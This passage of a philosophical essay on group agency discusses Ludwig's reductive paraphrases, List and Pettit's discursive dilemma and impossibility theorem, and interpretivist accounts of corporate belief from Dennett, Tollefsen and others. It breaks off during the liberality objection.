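When a press officer announces that a company will close a plant, it is hard to see how the thousands of employees who said nothing contributed to the announcement. This is a case of proxy agency, in which what one person does counts as something that another person or a group does. Ludwig's answer is that people can contribute to an event by helping to make it the kind of event it is, as well as by causing it. Moving a pawn is part of playing chess only because the players are following the rules. Similarly, the press officer's words are a company announcement only because the members of the company accept an arrangement that gives the press officer this role, and they all contribute by accepting it.

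"The company intends to close the plant" needs a further step, because it reports a plan rather than an event. In the spirit of Ludwig's account, one could restate it roughly as saying that the people who now hold the offices with authority over the plant each intend to bring about its closure together, under a shared plan and by procedures that the company's members accept as settling what the company does. Only individuals intend anything in this restatement, but it is much longer than the original and leaves open whether the company's members are its shareholders, its staff or both.

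A change of membership causes more trouble here than it did for the court. Suppose the board decides in March to close the plant in December, and shareholders replace the whole board in June. Before the new directors have read the minutes, the company presumably still intends to close the plant, although none of them has ever considered the matter. Ludwig could say that the new directors intend to carry out whatever their predecessors validly decided, unless they reverse it. This is plausible, but the restatement now has to mention the company's past decisions and the rules that keep them in force, and List and Pettit would say that these partly make up the company's intention.

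A different difficulty arises when a company's conduct looks intentional but nobody in it has the whole intention. One department of a bank might recommend a risky investment to customers while another, unaware of this, bets that it will fail. A critic might say that the bank deliberately profited from its customers' losses. Ludwig's analysis suggests that the bank did so only in the way that the two strangers set off the alarm. He may well be right, but he would then be correcting the critic's claim instead of restating it.

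### Three judges who each disagree with their court

Himmelreich's *The Paraphrase Argument Against Collective Actions* (2017) gives three counterexamples to the programme. In the first, a court must find a defendant guilty of breaching a contract if a majority of its three judges agree on each of three points: that the contract was valid, that the defendant breached it and that due process was followed. Each judge rejects a different point and accepts the other two. Every point therefore has two votes, and the court finds the defendant guilty although no judge thinks the defendant is guilty. Himmelreich concludes that the court's finding does not reduce to what the judges do.

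Ludwig replies that "find" can refer here either to each judge's own opinion about whether the defendant is guilty or to the official finding, which results from a procedure that no judge could carry out alone. His analysis implies that each judge helped to bring about the official finding, but not that each judge made it, any more than it implies that each of the four friends lifted the piano.

Himmelreich also argues that the court convicts intentionally although no judge intends the conviction. Ludwig holds that each judge does intend it. Before the vote, each intends that the three of them will convict if all three points get a majority. Once all three points have a majority, each intends that they convict, even while privately thinking that the evidence falls short. This seems right, since a judge who respects the procedure can sincerely intend to carry out its result.

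The reply depends on the sole agency requirement. Without it, if Judge 1 was an agent of the official finding, it would follow that Judge 1 officially found the defendant guilty, which is false. Ludwig, in *Individual and Collective Action*, defends the requirement against the philosopher Olle Blomberg, who denies that it applies to ordinary sentences about one person's action. Usage does not entirely support Ludwig. People say that Brunel built the Great Western Railway, though thousands of labourers did the digging. Ludwig can call this loose talk, but he then needs a way to distinguish loose from literal talk, which usage was supposed to provide.

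The judges' case is harder for Ludwig if the sentence is about belief. A finding is an event that several people can help to bring about, but believing that the defendant is guilty is not an event, so the piano analysis does not apply to it directly. On Roelofs's definition of joint belief, each person must hold the belief and they must be disposed to form joint intentions that fit it. That would suit friends or neighbours, but it cannot cover a court whose judges all reject the conclusion. To restate "the court believes that the defendant is guilty", one would have to replace the belief with an official position, and a realist will object that this changes the subject. Ludwig says that the only motive for ascribing beliefs to groups is the thought that groups are agents, and that his analysis of action removes this motive. But realists and interpretivists also ascribe beliefs to groups because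 such beliefs seem to explain what groups do.

### What a successful restatement would prove

A perfect paraphrase of every sentence about companies would defeat one argument for realism, the argument that group agents exist because the sentences about them are true. It would not show that there are no group agents, since on some views of existence, as Himmelreich points out, a thing can exist even if every claim about it can be paraphrased. A realist can also accept the paraphrase. If "the company intends to close the plant" is true in exactly the same circumstances as the long sentence about office-holders, a realist can say that the long sentence describes what it takes for a company to have an intention.

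Ludwig asks whether sentences about collective action can be true only if groups are agents, and sets aside whether some groups are in fact agents. Pettit argues that certain groups are organised in the way that makes something an agent. Ludwig writes that this argument is "entirely unconnected" with what makes sentences about collective action true.

Ludwig goes further in answering Himmelreich's other two counterexamples. One is a hive mind made of creatures that may not be full agents themselves. The other is a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which the citizens of China each do some simple task, such as pressing a button, and together control a human body as a brain would. The system butters a slice of toast, though no citizen does. Ludwig replies that if functionalism is true, this system is an individual agent. The sentence about the toast then has the same form as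 "I lifted the piano" and needs no restatement in terms of the citizens.

A realist can say the same about a company. "The company closed the plant" could be about one agent if the company is organised in the right way, and otherwise about many people who acted together. Usage can show that a speaker is not using a figure of speech, and grammar can show that "we built a boat" needs no agent beyond the builders. But the sentence about the company has the same wording on both readings, so we would have to know how the company works to choose between them.

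## Results about voting, and List and Pettit's realism

List and Pettit base their realism on how certain groups work. They set out the conditions for being an agent, then argue that some groups meet them. They use results about voting to show that such a group cannot always copy its members' views.

### The conditions of agency

*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises the conditions for agency from List and Pettit's 2011 book, *Group Agency*. An agent has representational states, such as beliefs, motivational states, such as desires, and the capacity to process and act on them. List and Pettit hold that each condition is necessary and that together they are sufficient.

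Their example is a small robot that moves around a tabletop setting fallen cylinders upright. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit retells it with bottles, cups and glasses. The robot scans the table, and when it detects a bottle on its side, it adjusts its movements to the bottle's size, shape and distance. A state inside the robot changes with the bottle's position and guides the robot's grip, so that state functions as a belief. A sunflower that turns with the sun does not count as an agent, because it responds to only one kind of change.

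Agents must also meet certain standards of rationality, at least in normal conditions. *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend 2013) lists three from Pettit's work. An agent's attitudes should fit the evidence and be consistent with one another, and the agent should tend to act on its beliefs in ways that satisfy its desires. The robot fails the first standard if odd lighting misleads it about where a bottle is, and it fails to get what it wants if it knocks a glass off the table. It is still an agent despite occasional failures like these.

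Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child act together, but Pettit denies that they are a group agent. Nothing about the group settles what it would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff instead. A company has standing procedures for deciding what to do in new situations, so there is usually a fact about how it would respond. A company also has to keep its judgments consistent, which is harder than it looks when they come from several people.

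### Three directors and a plant

Suppose three directors are deciding whether to build a plant. They agree that it will be profitable if demand holds and costs fall, and unprofitable otherwise. They disagree about whether demand will hold and whether costs will fall.

| | Demand will hold | Costs will fall | The plant will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
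| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority's are not. The board will build the plant if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion that follows, but not if it votes directly on whether the plant will be profitable, because that vote fails two to one. Neither procedure is obviously wrong, and switching between them changes the company's decision without any director changing an opinion.

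This is a discursive dilemma, in which the majority's judgments are inconsistent with one another even though each member's judgments are consistent. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first described the problem in courts, where it is known as the doctrinal paradox. Himmelreich's court, which convicted a defendant whom no judge thought guilty, is one example. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) show that the dilemma can arise in any group that bases its decisions on reasons. In one of their cases, the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Most think the danger is serious, most think the guard would work and most think they could afford the loss, but every employee opposes the purchase.

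The votes can take place on different days. List and Pettit imagine a political party that decides in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending on other things, and a majority may not want what the earlier decisions imply. Any organisation that keeps a record of its decisions can face the same problem.

### How often the votes clash

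In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2002) calculates how likely such a clash is. Each director can accept both premises, only the first, only the second or neither. If these four combinations are equally likely and the directors' views are independent, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely cases. The votes clash only when one director accepts both premises, another accepts only the first and the third accepts only the second. The directors can fill these roles in six ways, so the probability is 6/64, or about 9.4%.

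The probability rises to about 22% for 11 people and approaches 25% as the group grows. Each premise has an even chance of winning a majority, so both win about a quarter of the time. In a large group, only about a quarter of the members accept both premises, so the conclusion almost always loses.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If the probability that a member accepts both premises rises from 25% to 26%, and the probability of accepting neither falls to 24%, the chance of a clash in a group of 1,501 is about 61%, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. Other small changes make it approach zero instead. List (2005), in *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, also considers the assumption that every possible tally of how many members hold each view is equally likely. Three directors can produce 20 tallies, only one of which involves a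 clash, so on this assumption the probability is 5%.

A clash can be likely even when the members are fairly good judges. Suppose both premises are true and each member has a 60% chance of being right about each, independently. About 60% of a large group will accept each premise but only 36% will accept both, so the group gets the right answer if it votes on the premises and the wrong one if it votes on the conclusion. List shows that if members are equally good at judging both premises, the clash tends to disappear in large groups only once their chance of being right about each exceeds about 71%, the square root of one half.

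Real directors read the same reports and talk to one another, so their views are not independent. We therefore cannot use List's figures to estimate how often real boards face the dilemma, but the figures do show that it need not be rare. Some boards may also face it without noticing, because a board that votes only on whether to build does not learn what its majority thinks about demand and costs.

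### The impossibility theorem

A group might hope to avoid the problem by replacing majority voting with some other rule. List and Pettit proved that no rule can satisfy all of the following conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of views the members might have, as long as each member's own views are rational in the sense given in the last condition.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if the members swap views with one another, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
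- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
- **Rational output:** the group's judgments are complete, meaning that it accepts each proposition or its negation, and consistent, meaning that it never accepts both. They are also deductively closed, so the group accepts everything on its agenda that follows from what it already accepts.

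The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge a set of propositions that includes two independent ones, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true.

The example of the three directors shows why the result holds. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the board's judgment on a proposition can depend only on how many directors accept it. Two directors accept that demand will hold, two accept that costs will fall, and two accept that these things will not both happen. The board must therefore accept all three propositions or none, and either choice is irrational. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that demand will hold and costs will fall, although it has rejected each of these claims separately.

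The proof extends to larger odd-numbered groups by adding pairs of members whose views cancel out. In an even-numbered group, half the members can accept that both premises are true while the other half deny it. The rule then has to treat that claim and its negation alike, so the group accepts both or neither.

Anonymity excludes a dictator, because a dictator's opinion counts for more than anyone else's. Later versions of the theorem require only that there be no dictator, so they also cover rules that give some members extra votes.

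Systematicity is the most questionable of the conditions, and List and Pettit call it demanding. The directors regard demand and costs as their reasons for thinking that the plant will or will not be profitable, so they might sensibly vote on the first two questions and infer the answer to the third. The theorem therefore shows that a rational group has to give up at least one of the other conditions, not that groups cannot be rational.

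### Ways out

For each condition, List and Pettit ask what a group could do if it gave that condition up. The results for the three directors are as follows.

| Condition given up | What the group does | Result for the three directors |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Talks until the members' views are similar enough in structure | No clash, if the discussion succeeds |
| Anonymity | Lets one person decide | A would build; B and C would not |
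| Systematicity | Votes on the premises and infers the conclusion | The company builds |
| Completeness | Adopts only views with very strong support | No view on any of the three questions |
| Consistency or deductive closure | Keeps every majority judgment | The board's views still conflict |

The first method works even when members disagree, if there is an odd number of them and they can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The member in the middle is then in the majority on every question, so the majority's views are as consistent as that member's. The three directors cannot form such a line. The order B, A, C works for the two premises, but on the third question A says yes and stands between two people who say no.

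The fourth method requires more support as the number of questions grows. With three questions, the group accepts a view only if more than two-thirds of the members support it, which on this board means all three. This guarantees consistency because at least one member must then accept everything the group accepts. But a company that waited for this much support would leave many questions undecided, and List and Pettit think most groups could not get much done this way. They reject the last two methods because contradictory views are a poor guide to action.

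Giving some questions priority is more practical, and a group can do this by treating its earlier decisions as binding on later ones. But then the outcome can depend on which question came up first. The rule is also too rigid, as Pettit points out in a passage that Townsend quotes. Someone who notices that her beliefs imply something doubtful may reasonably give up one of those beliefs instead of accepting the implication, but a group that follows this rule cannot.

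Pettit therefore prefers a straw-vote procedure, which *Five elements of group agency* sets out in five steps:

1. The members vote on each issue as it arises.
2. They check whether the result is consistent with their earlier votes.
3. If it is, they adopt it, at least provisionally.
4. If it is not, they identify the smallest set of votes that conflict.
5. They remove the conflict by rejecting one or more of these votes.

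The three directors would adopt "demand will hold" and "costs will fall", and then find that their vote against the plant conflicts with those judgments. They might decide after further discussion that they had been too optimistic about costs, and drop the project. Or they might stand by both premises and build. If nobody is willing to give way, Pettit says, they fail as a group and may have to break up. A larger organisation could have a committee check for conflicts, or have the committee list the consistent sets of views and ask the members to choose one.

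### From the theorem to a mind of the group's own

List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes only as a whole. For example, on a second board, the first director might say yes to all three questions and the other two no to all three. Like the first board, this one is split two to one against the view that the plant will pay. But if both boards vote on the premises, the first builds and the second does not. So, given the procedure they have agreed to follow, the directors' opinions on all three questions together determine the company's judgment about whether the plant will pay, but their opinions on that question alone do not.

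This refutes any theory on which a company's judgment on a question always depends only on its members' judgments on that question, the simplest being the summative account. It doesn't refute more elaborate reductions, because Ludwig can include the directors' views about demand and costs, and their acceptance of the procedure, when he restates what the company decided.

Pettit also argues for a group mind by asking what voice the members follow when they act for the group. Thomas Hobbes thought they could authorise one person to speak for it, whose words would determine what it wants and thinks. But Pettit admits that such a group may be no more than one powerful individual with many helpers. Hobbes also thought the majority could speak for the group, but the discursive dilemma shows that the majority may contradict itself. So the members have to construct a voice for the group. When the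 three directors resolve their conflict, the board ends up with at least one view that most of them voted against, and the votes don't determine which one, so Pettit says the group has "a mind of its own".

Moen accepts that majorities can be inconsistent but denies that this requires a group mind. The directors notice the conflict, discuss it and settle it, and all of this reasoning takes place in individual minds. A premise-based rule produces the result mechanically, but Moen argues that members can still control the result by choosing the agenda or voting strategically.

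Moen is right that the theorem does not by itself show that any group has a mind. A spreadsheet could apply the premise-based rule to three strangers' answers, and we would not think that the strangers had become an agent. List and Pettit's case for group agency depends mainly on the conditions that the robot illustrates. The robot has no members whose views it could depart from, and a board whose members always agreed could also meet the conditions. The theorem does show that a group that meets them cannot always take its judgments from its members one question at a time.

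### What a spokesperson commits the company to

Pettit also uses the constructed voice to explain how a company can give its word. He distinguishes between reporting, avowing and pledging an attitude. Someone who tells a therapist "I seem to resent my brother" is reporting an attitude. If she later treats her brother warmly, she can say that she misread her own mind or that she has since changed it. Someone who avows an attitude gives up the excuse of having misread her mind, and someone who pledges one also gives up the excuse of having changed it.

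According to Pettit, a company's official statements are at least avowals. If a spokesperson announces that the company believes a plant will be profitable, and the company then acts otherwise, she cannot explain this by saying that she misread the evidence about what it believed. She has to resign, apologise on the company's behalf or find some other excuse, as Pettit puts it in a passage that Townsend quotes in *Groups with minds of their own making*. Pettit's explanation is that her words give the company the attitude, rather than describe one it already had, because the members go along with the voice that speaks for them.

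A company can also pledge its intentions. If it needs workers to accept lower wages now, it may promise to keep the plant open for five years. The benefits of being trusted give it a reason not to change its mind. Pettit does not think a company can pledge a belief in this way, because new evidence may require it to revise the belief.

This account has trouble with deception. Suppose the board secretly resolves to close the plant, managers begin to carry out the plan, and the press office then announces that the plant will stay open. If official words create the company's attitudes, it now intends to keep the plant open. But the plan to close the plant is guiding the company's conduct, so by List and Pettit's own conditions the company should count as intending to close it. Pettit could reply that the board's resolution is the voice the members are really following. That seems right, but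 it means a public statement can commit a company without revealing what the company thinks.

### Living matter and consciousness

Some philosophers think no arrangement of votes and procedures could give a company beliefs, because a company is the wrong kind of thing to have them. Searle holds that minds depend on the causal powers of brains. In his view, the right organisation alone does not make a system think, just as a computer simulation of digestion does not digest anything. He also distinguishes real attitudes from "as-if" ones, as when someone calls a dry lawn thirsty. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez applies this distinction to companies and argues that a company only behaves as if it had intentions.

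List and Pettit can answer that nothing in the lawn represents water or guides the lawn towards it, whereas a company has forecasts and plans that change with the evidence and guide what it does. The appeal to living matter is also awkward for companies, because their staff are alive. The objection has to be that the company *as a whole* lacks anything like a brain. Searle allows that something other than a brain could think if it had the same causal powers, so he needs to say which powers matter and why a company lacks them. For functionalists, the powers that matter are those that let a state represent things and guide action. If we met creatures from another planet who argued, planned and kept promises, it would be strange to withhold judgment about their beliefs until we knew their chemistry, so beliefs do not require our kind of matter. But the creatures may be conscious, so the example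 does not show that the right organisation is enough for belief.

Søren Overgaard and Alessandro Salice argue that a state is a belief only if whoever has it is disposed to bring its content to mind in a conscious judgment. Most people who believe that Paris is in France are not thinking about it at the moment, but if someone asks, they consciously judge that it is. If groups have no consciousness of their own, they cannot do this and so have no beliefs.

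One reason to accept this requirement is that it explains why much of the information the brain carries isn't belief. The visual system, for example, uses differences between the images in the two eyes to work out how far away things are, but few people would say they have beliefs about those differences. Under the requirement they don't, because they cannot bring this information to mind.

A realist can explain the example differently. Information in the early stages of vision is cut off from the rest of a person's reasoning, so she cannot report it, question it or use it in planning. A company's view about demand is available to the rest of the company's reasoning, because it appears in budgets, affects hiring and can be debated at the next meeting. This availability is awareness in List's sense, which does not require experience. Overgaard and Salice reply that a system with no experiences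 may not be capable of even this kind of awareness, and that the judgments they have in mind are conscious in the full sense. Their first reply needs a theory of consciousness. The second fits human beings well, but a functionalist will say that it describes how people have beliefs rather than what a belief is. The disagreement is therefore about belief in general, and results about voting cannot settle it.

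### Who does the reasoning at the start?

Townsend raises a puzzle that applies even if groups can have beliefs without being conscious. According to Pettit, a group becomes an agent by making its judgments rational. But if the group does this itself, it seems it must already be an agent.

Why should an inconsistent majority be a problem? In Townsend's example, a television station asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace one of two programmes, *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. Most want it to replace one of them, but most want to keep *Game of Thrones* and most want to keep *Mad Men*. The viewers disagree, and a different pair makes up the majority on each question, but they are not being irrational. The same would be true of the three directors if they were merely three people with opinions.

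Pettit can answer that the directors, unlike the viewers, share a purpose. Each director intends that they run the company together, much as each of Bratman's flatmates intends that they wash the dishes together. These intentions belong to individuals, but they give each director a reason to avoid contradictory decisions, which would defeat their shared purpose. Townsend accepts that this explains the pressure to be consistent without assuming that the group is already an agent.

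Townsend's doubts are about how the directors respond to the pressure. Pettit answers that the members jointly set up goals, procedures and roles, and that joint action does not require a group agent. Townsend objects that the straw vote is a form of reasoning. When a person notices a contradiction in her beliefs and removes it, she is in control, not the parts of her brain. By analogy, the group must be in control of a straw vote, and its members are only the machinery. Townsend doubts that people can intend to become machinery, and compares this to someone who wants to discover by accident that a partner is having an affair. She may want this to happen, but she cannot intend to bring it about, because then it would not be an accident.

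The comparison is unconvincing. A director who gives up her view about costs so that the board can agree knows what she is doing and why. Like Himmelreich's judges, she can intend the result even if she privately disagrees with it. Before a company exists, its three founders can meet, agree on a procedure and hold their first straw vote simply as people acting together. They might become a group agent only gradually, as the procedure comes to guide what they do in many kinds of situation.

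Townsend tentatively suggests that a group might become an agent partly because outsiders treat it as one, just as people sometimes become trustworthy because others trust them. Customers and lenders who hold a new company to its word give its members a strong reason to keep its decisions consistent. This seems a useful addition to Pettit's account, though the founders could probably begin the process without outsiders.

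The gradual answer solves the puzzle but also helps the sceptic. If the founders' own beliefs and intentions fully explain their first straw vote, those of the people in the room might explain the hundredth just as well. List and Pettit need to show that an explanation of the hundredth vote that mentions only individuals would leave something out.

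## Successful prediction as evidence: the interpretivist account

When fuel prices jump, a car dealer who has never met anyone on Ford's board can make a decent guess about what Ford will do with its largest models just by thinking about what Ford wants and what it must have noticed. Interpretivists hold that if such guesses reliably succeed, nothing more is needed for Ford to have beliefs and desires. Their case for group attitudes therefore doesn't depend on theorems about voting.

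### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of how such guesses work in *True Believers* (1981). One could predict when an alarm clock will ring from the physics of its parts, but it is much easier to assume that the clock works as its makers intended and look at the time on the dial. With a person or a chess computer, even the design may be too complicated to follow. Dennett thinks we then do best to adopt what he calls the intentional stance, which has four steps:

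1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants, in the light of what it believes.

For the second step, Dennett's rule is to assume that the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. If someone watches a friend load a gun, we assume the watcher knows it is loaded unless something unusual suggests otherwise. False beliefs need an explanation, which usually involves true beliefs. A woman may wrongly think a shop is shut because she correctly remembers that a reliable friend told her so.

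The interpreter starts by attributing basic desires, such as those for comfort and survival, and adds desires for whatever the agent thinks will serve them. The interpreter also assumes perfect rationality at first, and relaxes the assumption if the agent turns out to be forgetful or confused. Speech makes much more specific ascriptions possible. A diner can order a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of white Burgundy, but an interpreter could hardly tell from his silent behaviour that he wanted them.

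Predictions made from the intentional stance are rarely exact. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, and we often can't use the stance to narrow the choice further. We also can't use it to predict exactly what a stock trader will buy, though we may be confident that she won't buy shares in utilities today.

### Why Dennett thinks the pattern is real

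This procedure might seem to make beliefs a mere instrument for people who can't do the physics. Robert Nozick raised this worry by imagining Martians intelligent enough to predict everything we do from the movements of particles. They would no more need to ascribe beliefs to us than an engineer needs to ascribe them to a thermostat. We would then seem to be believers only relative to less intelligent observers.

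Dennett answers that these Martians would be missing something. If they watched a stockbroker telephone an order for 500 shares of General Motors, they could predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Unless the Martians see that all of these would have been ways of ordering 500 shares, they have missed a regularity that exists whether or not anyone notices it. Dennett says that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it would work is an objective fact.

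He also imagines a prediction contest in which a Martian and a human watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She repeats that her caller will be home within the hour with the boss, and asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. To reach the same prediction, the Martian has to calculate a great deal, including how the car will brake at a junction five miles away. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian.

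In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, even if nobody has found that description. His example is a picture made of ten rows of 90 dots, with ten black dots followed by ten white ones and so on along each row, forming black bars. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but a short rule describes the picture completely. If nine dots are the wrong colour, a list of exceptions can be added to the rule, which takes about 90 bits at ten bits per position. Even if a quarter of the dots are wrong, at random, an efficient code needs only about 730 bits on average. If half are wrong, no code can be expected to do better than 900. A pattern can therefore be real despite many exceptions, which matters because neither people nor companies are perfectly rational.

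His most elaborate example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. An arrangement of roughly ten trillion cells could work as a general-purpose computer, and so could play chess. An observer could predict its behaviour perfectly by applying the rule, but would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realised that it was playing chess could instead work out White's best move and predict that. This method would sometimes fail, but it would save an enormous amount of work.

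Passing the test is not enough for having beliefs, since a picture of black bars passes it and believes nothing. The short description must also be in terms of beliefs and desires. Another difficulty is that navigators exploit a real regularity when they treat the stars as points on a turning sphere, even though the sphere does not exist. Dennett could reply that the sphere was supposed to carry the stars around, whereas he does not think of a belief as a hidden thing that produces the pattern in someone's behaviour. On his account, to have a belief is to behave in a way that fits the pattern. This reply works only for someone who already accepts that account.

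The philosopher Jerry Fodor rejected this view, holding that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language. Dennett thinks some version of this hypothesis may well be correct, but that the pattern in our behaviour would be just as real if the hypothesis were false. He also holds that beliefs, as he understands them, have effects. A sign reading "Free Lunch" might draw a large crowd outside a restaurant in New York and a smaller one in Tokyo, where fewer people read English. To predict the difference, we need to know what passers-by will come to believe, and Dennett holds that anyone who finds a dependable difference of this kind has found a cause. He calls his position mild realism, though at the end of *Real Patterns* he declines to say whether it is a kind of realism or instrumentalism.

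### Davidson's requirement of speech

Dennett is willing to apply the intentional stance to clams and thermostats. Donald Davidson, whose view of belief is otherwise close to his, thought that interpretation requires speech. Suppose a dog wags its tail when its owner, the president of the United States, comes home. We could say it wags its tail because it believes its owner is home, or because it believes the president is home, but we cannot tell from its behavior which is right. We could ask a person. Davidson also held that having one belief about trees requires having many other beliefs about trees, and that we cannot check whether a creature has them unless it speaks.

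Davidson concluded that a creature cannot have thoughts unless it interprets the speech of others. On a more cautious reading, he meant only that we could never be justified in ascribing thoughts to a creature without language.

Companies do better than dogs by this standard. Ford publishes reports, signs contracts and answers letters from regulators. If its large vehicles are also its most profitable ones, we may be able to tell from these documents whether Ford expects sales of large vehicles to fall but hasn't noticed how this will affect its profits. A sceptic will object that Ford's employees wrote the documents, not Ford. An interpretivist can answer that they count as Ford's words if reading them that way makes the best sense of what Ford does next.

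### Ford and the Navy

Tollefsen (2002), in *Organizations as true believers*, works through two cases. In the first, fuel prices have risen and we want to know how Ford will respond. We assume that Ford is rational and so will try to maximise its profits. It wants to avoid losing money on its large vehicles, and it believes that people are less likely to buy them while fuel is expensive. We can therefore predict that it will discount these vehicles.

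The prediction does not mention any particular manager, and it would probably still hold if Ford's president resigned that morning. It could also be wrong, since Ford might cut production instead. The interpreter would then have to revise the ascription, perhaps by supposing that Ford expects fuel to stay expensive for years and sees no point in discounting.

The second case is about gunfire during a naval blockade. Under its published rules of engagement, the Navy fires in certain conditions at anyone it believes to have hostile intent. We can use these rules to explain why it fired at one ship and not another, and to predict what it will do. Suppose a boat counts as hostile under the rules if it ignores repeated warnings and keeps approaching. When a boat does this, we can ascribe to the Navy the belief that the boat is hostile and predict that the Navy will fire, even if the gunner privately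 suspects that the crew's radio is broken.

Tollefsen says that the rules embody the Navy's "rational point of view". Her dissertation, *Interpreting Organizations* (2002), describes this as the point of view from which an agent deliberates, and says that it carries authority and responsibility. An officer who asks what the Navy should do about the boat reasons from the Navy's point of view, and may have to set aside her own opinion of the blockade. A stampede has no such point of view from which its members could ask what it should do. Tollefsen's interpretivism is more demanding than Dennett's because it requires this point of view as well as behavior that an observer can make sense of. This brings it closer to List and Pettit's picture of a board that has to keep its judgments consistent.

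Tollefsen also holds that attitudes are dispositions of a whole system, not states inside it. On this view, saying that Ford believes demand will fall describes how Ford as a whole tends to act in a range of situations, such as when a supplier offers it a long contract for large engines. She objects to functionalism partly because people routinely ascribe beliefs to one another without knowing anything about the inner workings that produce their behaviour.

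Both examples are plausible, but they illustrate the method without testing it. Dennett requires a believer's behaviour to be "reliably and voluminously predictable". To show that Ford meets this standard, someone would have to write down many predictions in advance and count how many came true. Tollefsen also acknowledges that *Groups as Agents* relies on interpretivism without arguing for it. Her conclusion that organisations have beliefs therefore depends on an account of belief that a functionalist would reject.

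### The principle, and what counts as behaviour

Real interpreters make mistakes and disagree with one another. If Ford's beliefs depended on what some actual observer ascribed to it, Ford could believe one thing according to its dealers and another according to its bank. Interpretivists can avoid this by appealing to an ideal interpreter, who has all the facts about how something behaves and can process them. The principle is then:

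**An entity has certain attitudes if and only if an ideal interpreter would successfully predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent and ascribing those attitudes to it.**

The interpretivist account allows a company to have a belief that no outsider has noticed. Most interpretivists would take into account what the company is disposed to do as well as what it actually does.

Functionalists define belief by inner states rather than by an ideal interpreter. They usually hold that someone believes it is raining if she is in a state that responds in the right way to evidence of rain and, together with a desire to stay dry, leads her to take an umbrella. Suppose two airlines raise their fares whenever fuel is about to become more expensive. One employs forecasters, and the other copies the first one's fares. A functionalist can say that only the first believes that fuel prices will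 rise, because nothing in the second responds to evidence about fuel. To draw the same distinction, an interpretivist has to find a difference in how the two would behave, for example if the first airline went out of business.

The contrast between interpretivism and functionalism depends on a boundary between inner workings and outward behaviour. For a person, the skull roughly marks that boundary. A company has no equivalent, and its parts are people with behaviour of their own. If everything these people do counts as inner workings, the company has no behaviour left to interpret, because a group acts only through its members. A library team, for example, reshelves books only because its members put them back. But if everything the members do counts as the group's behaviour, including what they say to one another in meetings, the interpretivist can use the same evidence as the functionalist,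 and the two have little left to disagree about.

One proposal counts a member's act as part of the group's outward behaviour only when it engages with something outside the group. Shelving a book would then count, but discussing where the book belongs would not. This seems a sensible start, but some cases are hard to classify. A board may debate its plans in front of an outside lawyer, and a company may send its minutes to its auditors. The Navy's rules of engagement are also hard to classify. They are public, but the Navy also uses them to decide when to fire, so an interpreter who reads them is already doing more than watching the ships.

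### Looking inside the organisation

Some interpretivists think the interpreter should examine an organisation's inner workings. Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, argues that we should not ignore them as we ignore a person's brain processes. On Corver's internalist version of interpretivism, the main evidence for a company's attitudes should be what the members involved in its internal processes believe and intend.

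Ford might discount large vehicles in response to fuel prices or to clear stock before a new model arrives. Someone who knew what the pricing team was trying to achieve could tell which at once, while an outsider might have to wait months for Ford's conduct to reveal the reason.

Corver's claim is about evidence, so an interpretivist who thinks that a company's attitudes are patterns in its outward behaviour could accept much of it, since the pricing team's intentions would be a good guide to what Ford is going to do. Corver and the interpretivist would disagree if the inside evidence supported one belief and the best long-run predictions supported another. If the inside evidence settles the question even then, Corver's view is hard to distinguish from functionalism. It also gives individuals' attitudes such a large part that a reductionist may ask what the company's own attitudes add.

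List and Pettit are hard to classify for a related reason. They call themselves functionalists, but they also adopt Dennett's intentional stance. For example, an observer who assumes that their robot wants the cylinders upright can knock one over and predict that the robot will set it upright again. In *Group Agency* they write that a system's performance should settle which attitudes we ascribe to it, and that what it is made of is at best indirect evidence. This is an interpretivist rule, and some philosophers class them as interpretivists because of it. Functionalism and the intentional stance are compatible if a belief can help guide action without being a separate state inside the system.

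List has since moved away from interpretivism as defined here. In work published in 2021, he treats successful ascription as good evidence that something is an agent, rather than as what makes it one. On that view, an investigator could predict a company's conduct correctly for years and still discover that it had no beliefs, which strict interpretivism rules out.

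## Counterexamples to interpretivism: too many believers, and more than one right reading

The liberality objection is that if a thing has beliefs whenever people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, a great many things may have beliefs. The indeterminacy objection is that behaviour fits several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires equally well, so interpretation cannot settle which set something has. Philosophers first raised both objections about people and machines, and both take a different form for groups.

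### The lectern and the body run from Mars

Dennett raises the liberality objection himself, using the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with these attitudes would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett answers that attributing these attitudes gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would not move and made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

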